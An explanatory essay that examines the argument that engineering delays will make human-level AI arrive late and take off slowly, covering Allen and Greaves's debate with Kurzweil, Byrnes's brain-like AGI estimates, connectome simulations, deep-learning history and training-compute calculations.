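# Engineering delay in building human-level AI: from scientific theory to working, reliable software

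## The argument from engineering delay and the terms it uses

Engineering delay is the time between knowing in principle how a system could work and having one that people can use. In debates about artificial intelligence, the term comes up when people ask how long it would take to build a usable machine mind if someone understood tomorrow how intelligence works. A common answer is that it would take a long time, because software projects run late and first versions work badly. People who give this answer conclude that human-level AI should arrive late and change the world slowly. Others accept nearly all of the claims about engineering but doubt that the change would be slow.

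Human-level AI means an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a capable person can do, including learning new work by itself. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects such systems to come from algorithms resembling the brain's, proposes a test in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025): the system could write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human intervention. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Byrnes's account of superintelligence emphasizes the ability to figure things out over existing knowledge. For example, a superintelligence might know nothing about cryptocurrency on Monday and understand it better than any expert on Tuesday, after a day of reading and trying out the code.

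### From theory to reliable use

An imaginary program that learns the board game Go can illustrate the six stages between an idea and a usable machine. The first is theory, in which somebody works out on paper that a program could improve by playing against itself and favouring the moves that led to wins. The second is a first implementation, a few hundred lines of code that run on one laptop and play badly on a small board. In the third, engineers make the program fast and parallel, rewriting it to run thousands of games at once on specialised chips. The fourth is training, in which the program plays for some weeks while the engineers mostly wait. In the fifth, debugging, the engineers notice that the program gives up games it is winning, trace this to an error in how the code counts the score, fix the error and train the program again. The sixth is reliable use, in which strangers play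 against the program on their phones for months and it neither crashes nor gives up games it is winning.

The steps don't always happen in order, since a fault found in debugging can force engineers to revise the code or even the theory, and each revision may require another training run.

Byrnes gives almost the same list in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (revised 2026). Once a fully specified algorithm exists, he writes, people still have to implement it, iterate on it, adapt it to fast hardware, fix problems and run the training. He expects all this to add "only a couple years", but concedes that nobody can know for sure. This is one researcher's guess about a kind of AI that nobody has built. Byrnes accepts every stage and disputes only how long the stages take together. He forecasts superintelligence of this kind in 5 to 25 years, though he is unsure of both ends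 of that range, so on his figures most of the wait is for the theory.

The length of the delay also depends a good deal on what counts as "understanding how intelligence works". Byrnes measures it from the point where an algorithm is specified in full. Someone who measures it from a broad outline, such as a textbook might give, will count several more years of work as engineering, even though the two may agree on all the facts.

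### Learning algorithms and trained models

Programmers write ordinary software rule by rule. Byrnes gives a made-up example of tax-filing code that attaches two forms if the company is in California or Texas, and another form if the ledger shows 500,000 or more. When a rule is wrong, a person can find the line and change it.

Most of the content of a modern AI system comes about differently. What people write is a learning algorithm, the procedure by which a system changes itself in response to data. What the procedure leaves behind after training is the trained model. A very small case shows the difference. Suppose a program has to guess taxi fares from distances, and its guess is always w × distance, where w is a single adjustable number that starts at an arbitrary 0.2. The programmer supplies a rule for correcting w after each trip:

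new w = w − 0.01 × 2 × distance × (guess − true fare)

A trip of 3 kilometres costs 6 euros. With w at 0.2, the program predicts 0.6 euros, so the rule raises w to about 0.52. After twenty such trips, w is near 1.97 and still approaching 2, the correct price per kilometre. The programmer wrote the rule for adjusting w, but nobody entered the price of 2 euros into the program.

Large systems have billions or trillions of adjustable numbers rather than one. These numbers typically start out random, so the first outputs are useless, and training gradually adjusts them until the system works. People write the learning algorithm, which is short enough that they can reason about what each line does, but they leave the numbers to training because nobody knows which values would work and there are far too many to set by hand. The algorithm also doesn't determine what the model will be good at. Byrnes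 notes that the same learning algorithm can become very strong at chess or at Go, depending on the data and on the reward signal, which is a score for how well the system is doing.

This matters for any estimate of delay, because "turning a theory into software" covers two different jobs. Writing the learning algorithm takes skilled people, and the record of other programming projects is directly relevant to it. Producing the trained model takes chips, data and running time, and the number of programmers may matter very little. An error in the learning algorithm is an ordinary bug, but when the algorithm is sound and the trained model still behaves badly, there is usually no faulty line to correct. Engineers then have to change the data, the reward signal or the algorithm, and either train further or start again. Anyone who predicts long delays from the history of hand-written software therefore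 needs to explain which job the prediction is about.

### Timeline and takeoff window

Many statements of the argument conflate two forecasts: when human-level AI will arrive, called a timeline, and how long takeoff will last. Takeoff is the transition from the first obviously important systems to superintelligence, and the takeoff window is the calendar time it takes. The window begins at the relevance threshold, the point when people can plainly see that a line of research leads to human-level AI.

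Thomas Kwa draws the same distinction in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. He warns that his model covers the time until AI can take over AI research but not the time from then to superintelligence, which could be shorter than the model would suggest. Someone can have a definite view about the first period without having any view about the second.

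The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts both the arrival of the automated coder, an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company, and the speed of takeoff from there to superintelligence. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, the model gave a median arrival date in late 2030. Lifland pushed this back to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. The model also gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within three years. He raised this to 60%, in large part because the model leaves out the effects automation might have on chip production and the wider economy. His forecasts of a later start and a faster takeoff, made on the same day, are consistent with each other.

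These numbers are all uncertain. The project describes many of its inputs as intuitive guesses, and Kwa points out that changing a single disputed setting in its model can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. By April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved the median date of another of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

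Forecasters also measure takeoff from different starting points. Lifland starts from the automated coder, Kwa from an AI that surpasses human AI researchers, and Bostrom from human-level AI. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reports that he defines a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A "two-year" takeoff can therefore mean different things depending on the forecaster. The relevance threshold is the natural starting point for measuring how much warning the public would get, since from then on people outside the laboratory can see what is coming.

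A delay can shift the timeline without changing the length of the takeoff window. Suppose the theory arrives in year T, engineering takes B years to reach the relevance threshold, and superintelligence follows A years after the threshold. The threshold then falls in year T + B and superintelligence in year T + B + A, with human-level AI somewhere between the two. The takeoff window lasts A years, regardless of B.

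To use invented figures, if the theory arrives in 2030, B is five years and A is two, the threshold comes in 2035 and superintelligence in 2037. Now suppose the engineers lose three more years getting the program to run well on their chips. If they lose them before the threshold, the dates become 2038 and 2040, and the window is still two years. If they lose them after it, the threshold stays in 2035 and superintelligence again comes in 2040, so the window is five years. The amount of engineering is the same in both cases, but people have three more years' notice when the delay comes after the threshold.

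Bostrom's formula for takeoff leads to the same conclusion. He sets the rate of change in a system's intelligence equal to optimization power (the effort going into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). Engineering difficulty is a form of recalcitrance. High recalcitrance before the threshold makes the timeline late, but the window is long only if recalcitrance is high after the threshold and effort doesn't grow quickly enough to offset it.

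### The argument in numbered steps

With these terms the argument from engineering delay looks like this:

1. The software for human-level AI needs a scientific theory of intelligence first.
2. Turning that theory into software takes years.
3. The early versions will be full of defects.
4. Those versions will improve slowly.
5. Therefore usable human-level AI comes late, and its effects arrive gradually.

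Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves argued for a version of premise 1. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) sets out their argument step by step. Premise 2 draws on the common experience that software takes longer to build than its makers expect.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier is a good source for premise 3. In *One Half a Manifesto*, on the site Edge, he complains that "software breaks before it bends". A slightly wrong program may do nothing useful, whereas a slightly bent bridge still carries traffic. Lanier calls this brittleness and adds that faster processors do not cure it, because the problems they have to solve grow as well. He is writing about software in general, and trained models may not be brittle in the same way, since nobody writes their contents line by line.

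Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, gives premise 4 a mathematical form in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can design a successor only √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 40%. The next successor gains 19%, the one after that 9%, and so on. Multiplied together, the gains come to 2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …), which is 2, so the successors never exceed twice the first AI's intelligence.

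Naam's arithmetic is correct, but he assumes that difficulty grows with the square of intelligence. He allows that a takeoff could happen if difficulty grew in proportion to intelligence, or very nearly so. The calculation also covers only an AI redesigning itself and leaves out improvements that human engineers make. It tracks progress by version, not by year, so it gives a reason to expect small steps but no estimate of the time between them.

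If premise 1 is false, and engineers can reach human-level AI by trial and error, they do not need to wait for a theory, but premises 2 to 4 keep much of their force with "a workable method" in place of "a theory". The conclusion makes two claims that need different support. The first is that usable human-level AI will come late, which premises 1 to 4 support well enough if the delays they describe last many years. The second is that its effects will arrive gradually. This is a claim about what people outside the laboratory will experience, and the four premises are not sufficient to support it even if all of them are true.

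The Go program shows why. Imagine that it spends six years full of defects, improving a little each month, in a room that no outsider visits. In the seventh year the engineers release it and it beats every professional within a week. Its early versions were bad and improved slowly, just as premises 3 and 4 require, and yet the effect on the world of Go was sudden. To reach the second half of the conclusion the argument needs one more premise, which its defenders seldom state:

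4a. The slow improvement happens after the relevance threshold, where people outside the laboratory can see it.

In the main reply to the argument, Byrnes disputes this added premise for brain-like AI. He argues that engineers may finish most of the work before anyone sees an important system, in which case the delay would postpone takeoff without slowing it.

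## Whether the software has to wait for a theory of intelligence

The best-known case for premise 1 is Paul Allen and Mark Greaves's article "The Singularity Isn't Near", published in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. They were responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to overtake human intelligence around 2045, an event he calls the singularity. Kurzweil based the date on his "law of accelerating returns", according to which the computing power that a given sum buys grows exponentially. Allen and Greaves allowed that a singularity might happen one day but thought it was very far off, mainly because of the software.

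### Allen and Greaves's argument

Faster chips only run existing software faster, and Allen and Greaves argued that the smarter programs in Kurzweil's forecast require "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition" (quoted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, 2011, a blog post that reprints long passages from both sides). They believed that science had barely begun to develop this understanding. Brain science would have to speed up enormously to finish by 2045, and they gave two reasons to doubt that it would.

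One reason is that discovery is irregular. In passages reproduced on the web page *Existential risk from AI*, they describe slow laboratory work interrupted by unpredictable insights and, occasionally, by new frameworks that make scientists reopen questions they had thought settled. The other reason is what they call the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more closely, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated. An extract in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) applies this to the brain, where closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons.

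Allen and Greaves also considered whether engineers could do without the theory by duplicating a brain or by building something equivalent from scratch, two routes that AI Impacts separates in its summary. Against duplication, they argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not let a programmer simulate its flight, because the programmer would also have to know how the parts function together. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes this comparison. As for building from scratch, they judged that AI research was far from succeeding and was not improving exponentially, and they expected the complexity brake to slow it too. Premise 1 therefore depends on both routes failing, since the software would not have to wait for the theory if either one worked.

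### Kurzweil's reply

A week later, in *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) answered his critics' objection that his law is not a physical law and will hold only until it fails. He argued that the laws of thermodynamics also emerge from huge numbers of unpredictable events, since the behaviour of a gas is easy to predict even though nobody can say where any one molecule will be. He added that when one technology reaches its limits another takes over, as happened when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes. This is a reasonable defence of the trend in computing hardware, but it does little against premise 1, because cheaper chips do not by themselves give anyone an understanding of cognition.

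His argument from the genome is more relevant. Kurzweil took Allen to be claiming that every structure and circuit in the brain is unique, and he replied that this is impossible because the genome is too small to specify them one by one. Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* reports his estimate that the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, about half of which concerns the brain. That half is 200 million bits, and the brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, so there is roughly one bit for every 500,000 connections. The genome therefore cannot specify each connection and must encode rules that apply repeatedly, which fits the massive repetition Kurzweil points to in the cortex and the cerebellum. Experience adds a great deal more information, but, as he notes, AI systems can learn from experience too.

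The biologist PZ Myers, who wrote the Gizmodo article, objects that the genome does not encode the brain's design. It holds molecular tools and the rules for when cells use them, and the brain takes shape through cell interactions, of which biologists understand only a tiny fraction. Myers is right that nobody can work out the brain's design from the genome alone, because it takes a developing embryo to turn the genome into a brain. Kurzweil's figure may still give a rough limit on how much inborn design there is to discover, but it doesn't measure how hard the discovery will be. Even a small amount of information can take a long search to find, as when someone needs up to ten billion tries to guess the ten-digit code of a safe.

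Neither side had a way to measure progress. AI Impacts concluded that Allen's article offers too little support to evaluate its main claims, since "slow" and "far to go" don't show that a date will be missed without comparable measures of the speed and the distance. Myers had made much the same complaint in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), objecting that Kurzweil gave no baseline for his exponential growth and no way to tell how much people know now or how much they need to know. The exchange therefore can't settle a date, but it is easier to examine whether engineers need all this understanding in the first place.

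### Understanding enough to build

Steven Byrnes thinks a builder has to understand much less of the brain than a neuroscientist does. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* he divides the brain in two. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume, learns from scratch, starting from random settings as a large AI model does. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has built-in responses, such as goosebumps in the cold or a mouse's dash for cover when a dark shape expands overhead. It also sends the reward signals that train the Learning Subsystem. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone takes this picture seriously in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. In 2016 he had proposed that evolution gave the brain many specialised cost functions (scores that learning tries to lower) to train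 different parts of the cortex.

If this picture is right, most of the complexity that Allen and Greaves describe belongs to the trained model. An adult's concept of soy sauce is stored in connections that nobody wrote and that are hard to read. A scientist who wants to explain how the adult recognises soy sauce has to decode those connections, but an engineer who wants a machine that can learn about soy sauce needs only the procedure that produced them, just as the programmer in the taxi-fare example needed the correction rule and not the price per kilometre. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes thinks scientists could plausibly work out the key operating principles of this procedure within a decade or two, though it might take longer.

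Byrnes argues that a builder can leave out most of the instincts in the Steering Subsystem, though the long list of them makes it look like a harder case. The machine would need only those that get learning started, and he suggests curiosity and perhaps a drive to attend to human speech. Researchers have already had to add something like curiosity to game-playing programs. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, points come so rarely that a program acting at random almost never scores, and so has nothing to learn from. Curiosity alone might not be enough, because a curious machine could spend its time finding ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. A drive to attend to speech would require a program that tells speech from other sounds, which is trivial to make with today's tools. Byrnes considers social instincts unnecessary, citing high-functioning sociopaths, who understand the world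 and carry out elaborate plans without the usual set.

Byrnes says he doesn't really know what belongs on the short list. A competent researcher might get it right after a couple of tries, or it might prove extremely hard. The larger uncertainty is how much of the brain learns from scratch. He points out that the telencephalon, the part that includes the cortex, makes up 87% of the brain's volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. This suggests that flexible intelligence needs a lot of learning tissue. It is weak evidence about difficulty, though, because the volume of a brain region doesn't measure how hard it is to design.

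Allen and Greaves's complexity brake could still apply to the learning algorithm. If neuroscientists keep finding further learning mechanisms in the cortex, each more intricate than the last, the builder has to wait for the science. But the growing variety of known neurons and circuits does not by itself show that the learning algorithm is complex, since a simple procedure can produce complicated results.

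### Copying a nervous system

Someone who could copy a finished brain would need neither the theory nor the learning algorithm. Within days of Allen's article, Cannon (2011) argued against him in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning technology lets people simulate systems they do not understand.

The worm *C. elegans* is a good test of whether software can reproduce an animal's behaviour by copying its nervous system. It is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of the connections between them in 1986. OpenWorm, an open-source project that set out in 2011 to simulate the whole animal, has produced a detailed virtual body that wriggles forward when its muscles contract in the right rhythm. However, the programmers supply that rhythm instead of generating it with a simulated nervous system that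 has the worm's wiring. In 2024 a group at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence got further with a model worm that zigzags towards food, but they had to tune the connection strengths until the model's activity resembled recordings from real worms. No simulation yet reproduces the animal's full range of behaviour, which includes finding mates and learning to avoid harmful bacteria by their smell.

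The map shows which neurons touch, but not how strongly each connection acts. For many connections, it also doesn't show whether they excite or inhibit the next neuron. Some signals bypass the connections and travel as chemicals through the surrounding tissue. Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated worm neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. In 2023 they reported in *Nature* that the responses often differed from predictions based on the anatomy.

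The fruit fly has given better results. In October 2024 the FlyWire collaboration published the wiring of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a running model. They used the same simple equation for every neuron, which adds up incoming signals, lets some of the total leak away and fires when the total passes a threshold. They set the strength of each connection from the number of contact points, and its sign from the chemical that the neuron probably releases. When they switched on the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, and the model correctly identified neurons that real flies need to start feeding. It also made good predictions about how flies groom their antennae.

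Nothing in that model is active until someone stimulates it, and it has no hormones, hunger or learning. It can't remember which odour came with an electric shock, as a real fly can. This matters especially for Byrnes's argument, because he sees the mushroom body, where flies store such memories, as a relative of the human cortex.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, also in 2024, used training to fill in the missing information instead. They built a network with the known wiring of the fly's visual system and set its connection strengths by training it to detect motion. The model's neurons then responded much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies. In 2025 Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues did not use the wiring at all. They trained an artificial network by trial and error to control a simulated fly body, which walks and flies realistically.

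Allen and Greaves were right that a diagram is not enough, but what the worm's map lacks is mostly measurements. A biologist who knew every connection's strength and sign might get a simulation working without understanding the worm any better, and Cannon's argument requires only that this be possible. The worm is also an awkward test of premise 1, because so much of its behaviour is inborn. Byrnes looked briefly at *C. elegans* and found a report of two pathways for smell, one for learning and one for innate responses, but he could not tell how far the learning pathway starts from scratch. Copying a mostly innate nervous system means recovering thousands of evolved details, and a learning algorithm is attractive because it makes most such details unnecessary. Copying remains a remote route to human-level AI, because a human brain has over half a million times as many neurons as a fly's.

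### Deep learning ran ahead of its theory

Building from scratch looked no more promising in 2011. Allen and Greaves wrote that the best medical diagnosis programs knew the body in detail but could not deduce that a tightrope walker would have a great sense of balance. A commenter in *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a discussion thread about the article, guessed that by the time a machine could deduce this, human-level AI would probably not be far off. Today's chatbots make that inference easily, though their developers had no theory of common sense and did not copy the brain. The historian of science Matthew Cobb says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all".

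The developers did have some theory. The rule for correcting w in the taxi-fare example comes from calculus. The squared error of a guess is (w × distance − true fare)², and the slope of that error with respect to w is 2 × distance × (guess − true fare). The rule subtracts a hundredth of the slope from w, which moves w towards a smaller error. With a single adjustable number, the error curve is bowl-shaped, and small enough steps provably lead to the bottom. Backpropagation, which researchers popularised in 1986, calculates the corresponding slope for every adjustable number in a network with many layers.

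Calculus does not guarantee a good result when the error surface has billions of dimensions and is not bowl-shaped. Nor does it explain why a network that fits its training examples should cope with new ones. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the second problem in 2017 by training ordinary image-recognition networks on a standard collection of small photographs whose correct labels they had replaced with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, which showed they could memorise the whole collection. Yet when trained on the true labels, the same networks classified most new photographs correctly, even though the usual theory attributed such success to a model's limited capacity to memorise.

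Engineers have also relied on techniques whose original explanation was later contradicted by experiment, or that had no explanation. Batch normalization, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, rescales the signals between a network's layers and makes training much faster. They attributed the benefit to steadier signals, because without rescaling each layer has to keep adjusting as the layers before it change. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues added noise after the rescaling to make the signals unsteady again, and the networks still trained about as well. By then the technique was standard in image recognition. In 2020 Noam Shazeer proposed a change to one component of language models and offered no explanation for why it worked, crediting "divine benevolence". Many developers have since adopted it.

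Backpropagation lets engineers search far more efficiently than evolution did, because it shows which way to adjust every number in a network at once, while evolution has to wait for a lucky mutation. Researchers still choose the designs by experiment, but they can try a new one on a small network in an afternoon. These advantages weaken an objection raised by an imagined sceptic in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, which uses the history of flight to argue against appeals to the brain's complexity. The sceptic objects that evolution took billions of generations to produce birds, and that engineers might have to proceed by the same kind of trial and error.

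The record refutes premise 1 only for the abilities AI systems already have. A defender can still hold that the remaining progress to human-level AI requires a real theory of cognition. To make this persuasive, the defender would have to name an ability that human-level work requires and explain why trial and error can't produce it. The tightrope example was one such attempt, and its failure doesn't show that every other attempt will fail.

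### Whether a workable algorithm already exists

Only a weaker version of premise 1 holds. Developers need a learning algorithm that can produce a trained mind, but they don't need to understand that mind in advance. People disagree about whether anyone has such an algorithm yet.

According to a summary in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes argues that today's large language models are not human-level AI, and that a focus on benchmarks and "book smarts" obscures large gaps in their ability to plan and carry out long projects on their own. *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers*, a paper from the University of Illinois, goes further, contending that devices would need new computing paradigms to replicate humans. But replicating a human being is a stricter standard than doing a capable person's intellectual work. A commenter in the 2011 thread similarly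 complained that Allen was too focused on replication.

On the other side, the forecasts by the AI Futures Project and by Thomas Kwa at METR extrapolate from current AI research to the point where AI automates the researchers' own work. Both depend on today's learning algorithms being good enough to get there with the sort of improvements developers already make every year, but neither proves that they are. The gaps Byrnes describes are at least observable, so the dispute should narrow as developers give language models longer projects to finish alone.

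If the forecasters are right, premise 1 causes no further delay. If Byrnes is right, the software has to wait for a discovery, and it is hard to say for how long. Allen and Greaves argued that Kurzweil could not count on a breakthrough by 2045 because scientific breakthroughs come irregularly, but that irregularity also means nobody can rule one out by then.

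## How long it takes to turn a learning algorithm into a trained system

Byrnes is waiting for somebody to discover a learning algorithm that could produce a human-level mind. According to premise 2, engineers would still need years after its publication to turn it into a working system. Byrnes's 2021 post *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* estimates how many, considering the tools, the training time and the number of training runs separately.

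Byrnes assumes that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm that differs fundamentally from deep neural networks, the many-layered networks behind today's AI. He also assumes that people could understand this algorithm, though nobody does yet, and that somebody will eventually work it out and use it to build AI that transforms the world before any other method does. He writes that he doesn't exactly believe these assumptions, and he offers no evidence for them. His estimate applies only if they are true.

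If they are, he finds it plausible that the world would be less than ten years from "optimized, tested, well-understood, widely-used, industrial-scale systems" for training such minds. By "plausible" he means a probability above roughly 25%, so he may still think ten years or more is likelier. The estimate covers the time until these systems are in widespread industrial use, and the first system that works at all would presumably come sooner.

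### Seven years from AlexNet to GPT-2

Byrnes bases his estimate for the tools on the history of deep neural networks. In 2012, AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and convinced many researchers that the approach worked. DeepMind patented deep Q-learning, a way of learning games by trial and error, in 2014. The software libraries TensorFlow, released in 2015, and PyTorch, released in 2016, spared researchers from writing network code from scratch. Google's first chip for neural networks also dates from 2016. By 2019, OpenAI had GPT-2, a language model with more than a billion adjustable numbers. The period from AlexNet to GPT-2 is about seven years, though Byrnes warns that he doesn't know this history very well.

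He then shortens the seven years to between three and six, because a new learning algorithm would start from better conditions than existed in 2012. Companies already own servers full of suitable chips and employ people who know how to split a calculation across them. Investors are used to spending millions on a single training run, which would have seemed unusual in 2012.

Starting the count at AlexNet makes the delay look short, because AlexNet was already a fast implementation of a much older learning algorithm. Its designers trained it in under a week on two graphics cards. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues had used the same algorithm to train a similar but far smaller network to read handwritten postcodes. Counting from then, it took thirty years to reach GPT-2. Most of the extra time went on waiting for faster chips and larger collections of labelled pictures. Developers of a brain-like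 algorithm would not have to wait for chips if it needs as little computing as Byrnes thinks. If it needs much more, 1989 is the better starting point.

The chronology is too pessimistic in another respect. Researchers spent some of those seven years on work other than engineering. GPT-2, for example, uses a network design that nobody had published before 2017. Byrnes assumes that the engineers start with a finished algorithm, so they could skip at least some of that other work.

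The assumptions are also in tension with the discount, because the more the new algorithm differs from deep neural networks, the less of the existing equipment will suit it. Byrnes expects engineers to have to rebuild some of the software libraries, specialised chips and teaching materials. In 2019, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, two engineers at Google, reported that capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images, ran badly on the available chips and software because both had been tuned to the operations that ordinary networks use. Capsule networks are still neural networks, so an algorithm that searches through small programs, one of the possibilities Byrnes mentions, might suit the chips even less.

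A commenter on the post reports working with two colleagues to turn a rough mathematical paper about a new learning algorithm into fast, parallel software that solved a practical problem, in less than a year. The software was small enough to run on a wrist-worn device, so the example is weak evidence about training runs that use thousands of chips.

Byrnes has since become more optimistic. His figure of "only a couple years" for the whole engineering stage dates from the January 2026 revision of *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*. Before the revision he had put it at under ten years, maybe under five, while allowing that it could take longer. His list of changes does not explain the lower figure. The revised text refers readers to a reply he wrote in 2024 to Dileep George, an AI researcher who also expects progress to come from brain-like algorithms. There Byrnes argued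 that the existing workforce, software and chips could switch to a better algorithm very quickly, and that training would take months. He had made both points in 2021, more cautiously, so the new figure seems to reflect greater confidence in the same arguments. (His forecast of 0 to 2 years is for takeoff, not for this stage.)

### Thirty years of experience in 140 days

Once the software exists, it has to be run. Byrnes takes his starting figures from a 2020 draft report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which forecast AI progress partly by comparing computers with brains. One of her comparisons, the "lifetime anchor", estimates the computing needed to simulate a brain from birth to adulthood. An earlier report by Joe Carlsmith suggested that about 10¹⁵ operations per second would match a brain, and thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds.

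10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

Byrnes uses AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that learned to play the video game StarCraft II, as an example of the speed of a real training run. He says its training took 10²³ operations over 14 days. A run ten times as large on the same equipment would take ten times as long.

(10²⁴ ÷ 10²³) × 14 days = 140 days

Thirty years is about 10,950 days, so the system would live through its experience at about 80 times the speed of a person.

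The 14-day figure is for the version of AlphaStar that DeepMind announced in January 2019. The stronger version described in *Nature* later that year trained for 44 days, which fits the figure of 10²³ operations better. Using 44 days instead of 14, the thirty years would take 440 days, at about 25 times human speed. This is roughly three times the earlier estimate, but still only a little over a year.

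A larger disagreement concerns the 10²⁴ operations, which Cotra multiplied by about 1,000, partly because manufactured devices tend to need much more energy than their natural counterparts. Byrnes thinks this counts the same inefficiency twice, since Carlsmith's figure already expresses the brain's work in operations that a computer would have to do. He expects the right multiplier to be well below one, at least after engineers have spent a few years improving the code. He gives the example of a loop of thirty neurons with a wave of activity circling through it. A programmer who understood what the loop was for could replace the simulation of thirty cells with one line of code that calculates a sine wave.

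This is a good reason to expect savings where engineers understand what a circuit does, but the first implementation will include few of those savings. In his 2023 post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimates hardware requirements as of three years after the method becomes widely known. He would allow more time if the method stayed secret and only a few people could work on it.

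Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. One of her reasons was that many companies could already have paid for a training run of that size, at about $10 million in 2019 prices, yet none had produced a transformative system. Byrnes replies that the companies couldn't have run the necessary algorithm because nobody had discovered it.

Newer equipment makes the amount of computing less of a worry. In 2024 xAI assembled a cluster of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Memphis. Each chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. If the chips averaged 40% of that, the cluster would perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, and even with Cotra's multiplier of 1,000 it would need less than ten months. These times are only possible if 100,000 chips can share the work without waiting for one another.

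The 140-day estimate depends on the same kind of assumption. Byrnes says it holds only if the new algorithm can be divided among chips at least as well as AlphaStar was. Neurons in a brain constantly exchange messages, and chips running a similar algorithm may spend most of their time passing messages to each other. In 2015, AI Impacts compared how fast brains and supercomputers move messages internally and found that the best machines could not quite keep up with a brain in real time. The supercomputer record on this measure rose only about fourfold between 2014 and 2021. If communication between chips limits training speed, training on thirty years of experience could take decades.

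Byrnes believes the comparison exaggerates the problem, because AI Impacts used a test that sends messages between randomly chosen points, whereas most connections in a brain are short. He imagines 400 chips, each simulating a 13.5-millimetre cube of brain. Most messages would then begin and end on the same chip, and he estimates that traffic between chips would fall about a thousandfold. A different way of counting nerve fibres gave him about 17 times as many crossings between cubes, which would still leave the traffic more than a hundred times lower. He says that he isn't an expert on parallel computing and advises readers to treat the figures with great caution. They do show that the benchmark alone gives no reason to expect decades of training.

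### Whether the machine needs a childhood

People often assume that a machine that learns as a child does will need as many years as a child. They reason that a five-year-old has had five years of experience, so a machine with the same learning algorithm would be about as capable after five years. On this view, faster chips would hardly matter, because the machine would still need those years of experience.

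Byrnes answers that children learn slowly for reasons that do not apply to a computer. Neurons are perhaps ten million times slower than silicon chips. A machine running at 80 times human speed would get through eighteen years of experience in 82 days, if the experience arrived fast enough. It could take in books, recorded videos and virtual environments faster than real time. Byrnes also doubts that the machine needs thirty years, because the brightest 15-year-olds program better than most adults, even though they have not spent every minute learning efficiently.

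Several copies of the machine might also learn at once. After a commenter raised this possibility, Byrnes posed the puzzle of whether engineers can combine such copies into one machine that knows everything they learned. In his example, engineers make ten copies of a machine that has learned as much as an eight-year-old. For an hour, one copy reads about trucks, another watches a programme about baking, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and so on.

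Today's AI systems can train faster by running many copies in parallel and merging what they learn. DeepMind reported that each version of AlphaStar gathered up to 200 years of StarCraft experience in 14 days of training, which required playing many games at the same time. Byrnes imagines a biologist objecting that the brain's learning algorithm could not do this, because brains did not evolve to merge. The commenter finds this unconvincing. Animals cannot split into copies and rejoin, so the fact that they never do is no evidence about whether their learning algorithm would allow it. This seems right, but it doesn't show that merging would work, which nobody can test until somebody has the algorithm.

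Even when merging works, some of the learning has to happen in order, because a student who can't multiply won't get far with exponents. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the thirty years must happen in sequence and copies can share the other half. With enough copies, the shared half takes almost no time, but the sequential half still takes fifteen years at human speed, or about ten weeks at 80 times human speed. Byrnes is "cautiously optimistic" that parallel experience would save some time, but he doesn't know how much. His 140-day estimate doesn't rely on this saving, because it assumes a single stream of experience.

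The commenter also points out that learning from more examples at once reduces the number of sequential training steps. Jonas Geiping and colleagues showed this in 2021 with an image-recognition network. Training usually updates a network after each small batch of images, and theirs had needed 117,000 updates this way. When they updated it only after each pass through the whole image collection, 3,000 updates were enough. With unlimited chips, training could in principle have finished 39 times sooner. However, the brain seems to learn from one experience at a time, and an algorithm that does the same might gain less from processing many at once.

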